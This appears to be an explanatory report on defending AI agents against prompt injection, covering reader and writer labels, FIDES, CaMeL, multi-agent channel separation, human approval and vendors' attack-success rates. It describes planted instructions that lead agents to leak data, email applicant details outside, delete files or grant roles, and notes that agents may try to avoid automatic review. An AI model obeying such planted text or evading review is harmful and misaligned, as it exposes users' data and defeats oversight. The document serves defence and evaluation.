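The software can't tell which passages influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined labels of everything in the context window. The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone with access to the destination is on the data's reader list. It may take a consequential action, such as deleting a file, only if the company trusts everyone on the writer list. Ordinary software enforces both rules, so they hold even if the planted text has completely misled the model.

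Suppose 500 people have accounts in a company's workspace, and six of them share a private channel about a merger. An outside contractor, who has an account but isn't one of the six, posts a message in a public channel. One of the six asks the agent for a progress report, and the agent reads both the private channel and the contractor's message.

Only the six people in the private channel may read both sources, so only they may read the report. Its possible writers are the six and the contractor, but the company trusts only the six to direct changes to the project.

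| What the agent tries next | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the person who asked | Allowed | She is one of the six |
| Post the report in the private channel | Allowed | Only the six can see it |
| Post it in a channel with the six and two others | Blocked | The two others may not read the private channel |
| Post it in a public channel | Blocked | 494 people may not read the private channel |
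| Send it to the contractor | Blocked | He may not read the private channel |
| Open a web address that contains part of it | Blocked | The site's owner could read it |
| Delete a project file | Blocked | The contractor may have influenced the decision |
| Add someone to the private channel | Blocked | The contractor may have influenced the decision |

In the table, a plain message has to pass only the rule about readers. Costa and colleagues made a similar exception in their Slack tests for messages without URLs. This condition matters because of Slack's link previews.

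If the agent had read only the private channel, it could have deleted the file but couldn't have posted the report publicly. If it had read only the contractor's message, it could have posted a summary to all 500 people but not deleted anything. In the earlier example of the agency guest, the rule about readers would have kept the salaries out of the channel because the guest could read that channel.

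### Working with untrusted text

The rules also block harmless work. Even if the contractor's message had been about lunch, the agent couldn't have deleted the file after reading the message. As an agent works, it collects more labels and can take fewer actions.

FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and can return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an attacker's instructions, so a company could let the agent act on it. In the example, the second model could report whether the contractor's message confirms that a document is finished, and the agent could then update the project's task list.

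Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its main model writes a complete program from the user's request, including every tool call, without seeing the data the program will process. A second model, which has no tools, handles documents and messages. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and allows or refuses each tool call. Planted text can change a value, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

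A person can also make an exception to a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases particular secret information, from endorsement, which lets the agent treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, the six could declassify a sentence announcing the merger. A GitHub maintainer who labels a stranger's issue as safe for the agent is endorsing it.

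### How secure and useful the agents were

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software, with attacks planted in the data. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 152 attacks without protection and none with the label rules on, whether or not it used FIDES's variables. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

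The rules made the agents less useful when nobody was attacking. Averaged across the four kinds of software, the agent completed 84% of its tasks without protection, 42% under the label rules and 50% with FIDES. Some failures were by design, since many of the banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

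Reports on CaMeL's usefulness differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original results as almost complete protection with comparable task performance. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system completed 59 but provided less complete protection.

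CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even the smaller drop is large for a company whose staff expect an assistant to finish what they ask.

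Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness that allows an attack like the ServiceNow one. They gave CaMeL to three agents, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database couldn't change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

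They fixed this by making each agent pass instructions and data to the next through separate channels. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, the success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and to zero with the separate channels. The same separation might have stopped ServiceNow's categorising agent from passing on the attacker's instructions as an ordinary task, although ServiceNow's software would have had to track where the text came from.

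Separating the two models isn't enough to protect the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports another rerun of CaMeL, in which 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model when the rules about tool calls were off. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Labels also don't solve the problem of a user who tells the agent to follow a document's instructions exactly, because she has then given the document's author her authority and the software can't tell which instructions she would have rejected.

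### Earlier attacks under the label rules

| Earlier case | Rule that would have stopped it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI and GeminiJack | Readers | The attacker's web server isn't a permitted reader |
| GitHub MCP server and GitLost | Readers | The public may not read the private files |
| ServiceNow's copied ticket | Readers | The attacker may not read the restricted ticket |
| ServiceNow's administrator role | Writers | The request came from someone the company doesn't trust to assign roles |
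| Cline's triage agent | Writers | A stranger's title led to the installation |
| The marketer asking for the profit margin | Readers | He may not see the figure |
| ConfusedPilot's sales report | Neither | The agent only gave a false answer |

The first row assumes that the software checks links and images in the agent's answers as well as its tool calls. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless by default, though Costa and colleagues note that a developer can check them too. The marketer's row matches the strictest of the three permission designs for agents in shared channels.

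GitHub is building both kinds of label into Agentic Workflows but enforces only the integrity labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that these are the author grades. The software also tracks which data came from private repositories, but doesn't yet stop the agent from publishing it elsewhere. A maintainer can prevent a leak like GitLost by limiting the workflow to named repositories. Otherwise, the workflow's filter covers every repository its token can open.

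### Human approval

Approval can stop an attack only if the software requests it for the harmful action and a person is there to read the request. ServiceNow's supervised execution could have met both conditions. In the Slack AI and GeminiJack attacks, no tool call carried the data out, so there was nothing to approve. Agents on GitHub Actions usually run with nobody watching, and Copilot Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without asking for approval.

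The person also has to notice the problem, and confirmation fatigue makes that less likely. Costa and colleagues add that attackers can use social engineering to get a request approved.

Automatic approval reduces the number of requests, but the software must still decide which ones a person should see. According to *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026), GitHub began a public preview in July 2026 in which agents attach a reason and a confidence level to their changes to issues. Uncertain changes can go to a person for approval. This catches ordinary mistakes better than attacks, because text that causes the model to make a change could also cause it to report high confidence in that change.

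A second model can review an agent's actions without getting tired. But if the attacker's text appears in the proposed action, the reviewing model reads it too. The agent may also try to avoid the review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (a safety report published with a model), evaluates whether the models respect automatic review.

Labels would give a company a better basis for deciding when an agent should ask the user for approval. The agent could act without approval when the rules allow it and ask only when a rule blocks an action. It could then explain the problem, for example that 494 people outside a six-member channel would see a report that draws on it. In Invariant's demonstration, the user would have received only one such request.

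### Vendors' figures for 2026

Model makers also train their models to ignore planted instructions and put filters around the models. Schneier, TechRepublic and VentureBeat quote success rates from several 2026 system cards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
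| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests of planted text | 1 | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, without safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The rows are comparable only within the same setting. Gray Swan's benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, according to TechFeed. The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat's report on that model's card, in which an automated attacker adapted its text. VentureBeat's earlier report on Opus 4.6 gives a rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. The model was the same, so the difference came from the tools and the setting.

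Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. This matters most for shared agents, because an attacker can send them requests directly.

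In adaptive tests, attackers change their text in response to earlier failures, and they have succeeded against every leading model examined at scale. Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried on it, even without CaMeL, but on Gray Swan's benchmark attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, and describes an automated attacker trained to find new weaknesses.

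A model that resists attacks well on average can still be weak in a particular job. Luna had the lowest attack success rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests of planted text, but it was the only model that followed any attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of planted instructions. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and publishes the results, which could make models easier to compare than they are using vendors' cards. But it also does private work for the laboratories whose models it rates.

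Better training would probably have stopped the cruder attacks in the earlier cases, though Claude Opus 4.5 still installed Khan's package. It could also have helped the sales director in the ConfusedPilot example. The other controls would not have protected him, because the saleswoman was allowed to share her report and Copilot took no action that needed approval. A model that ignored her sentence about overriding other reports would have shown him both sets of figures.
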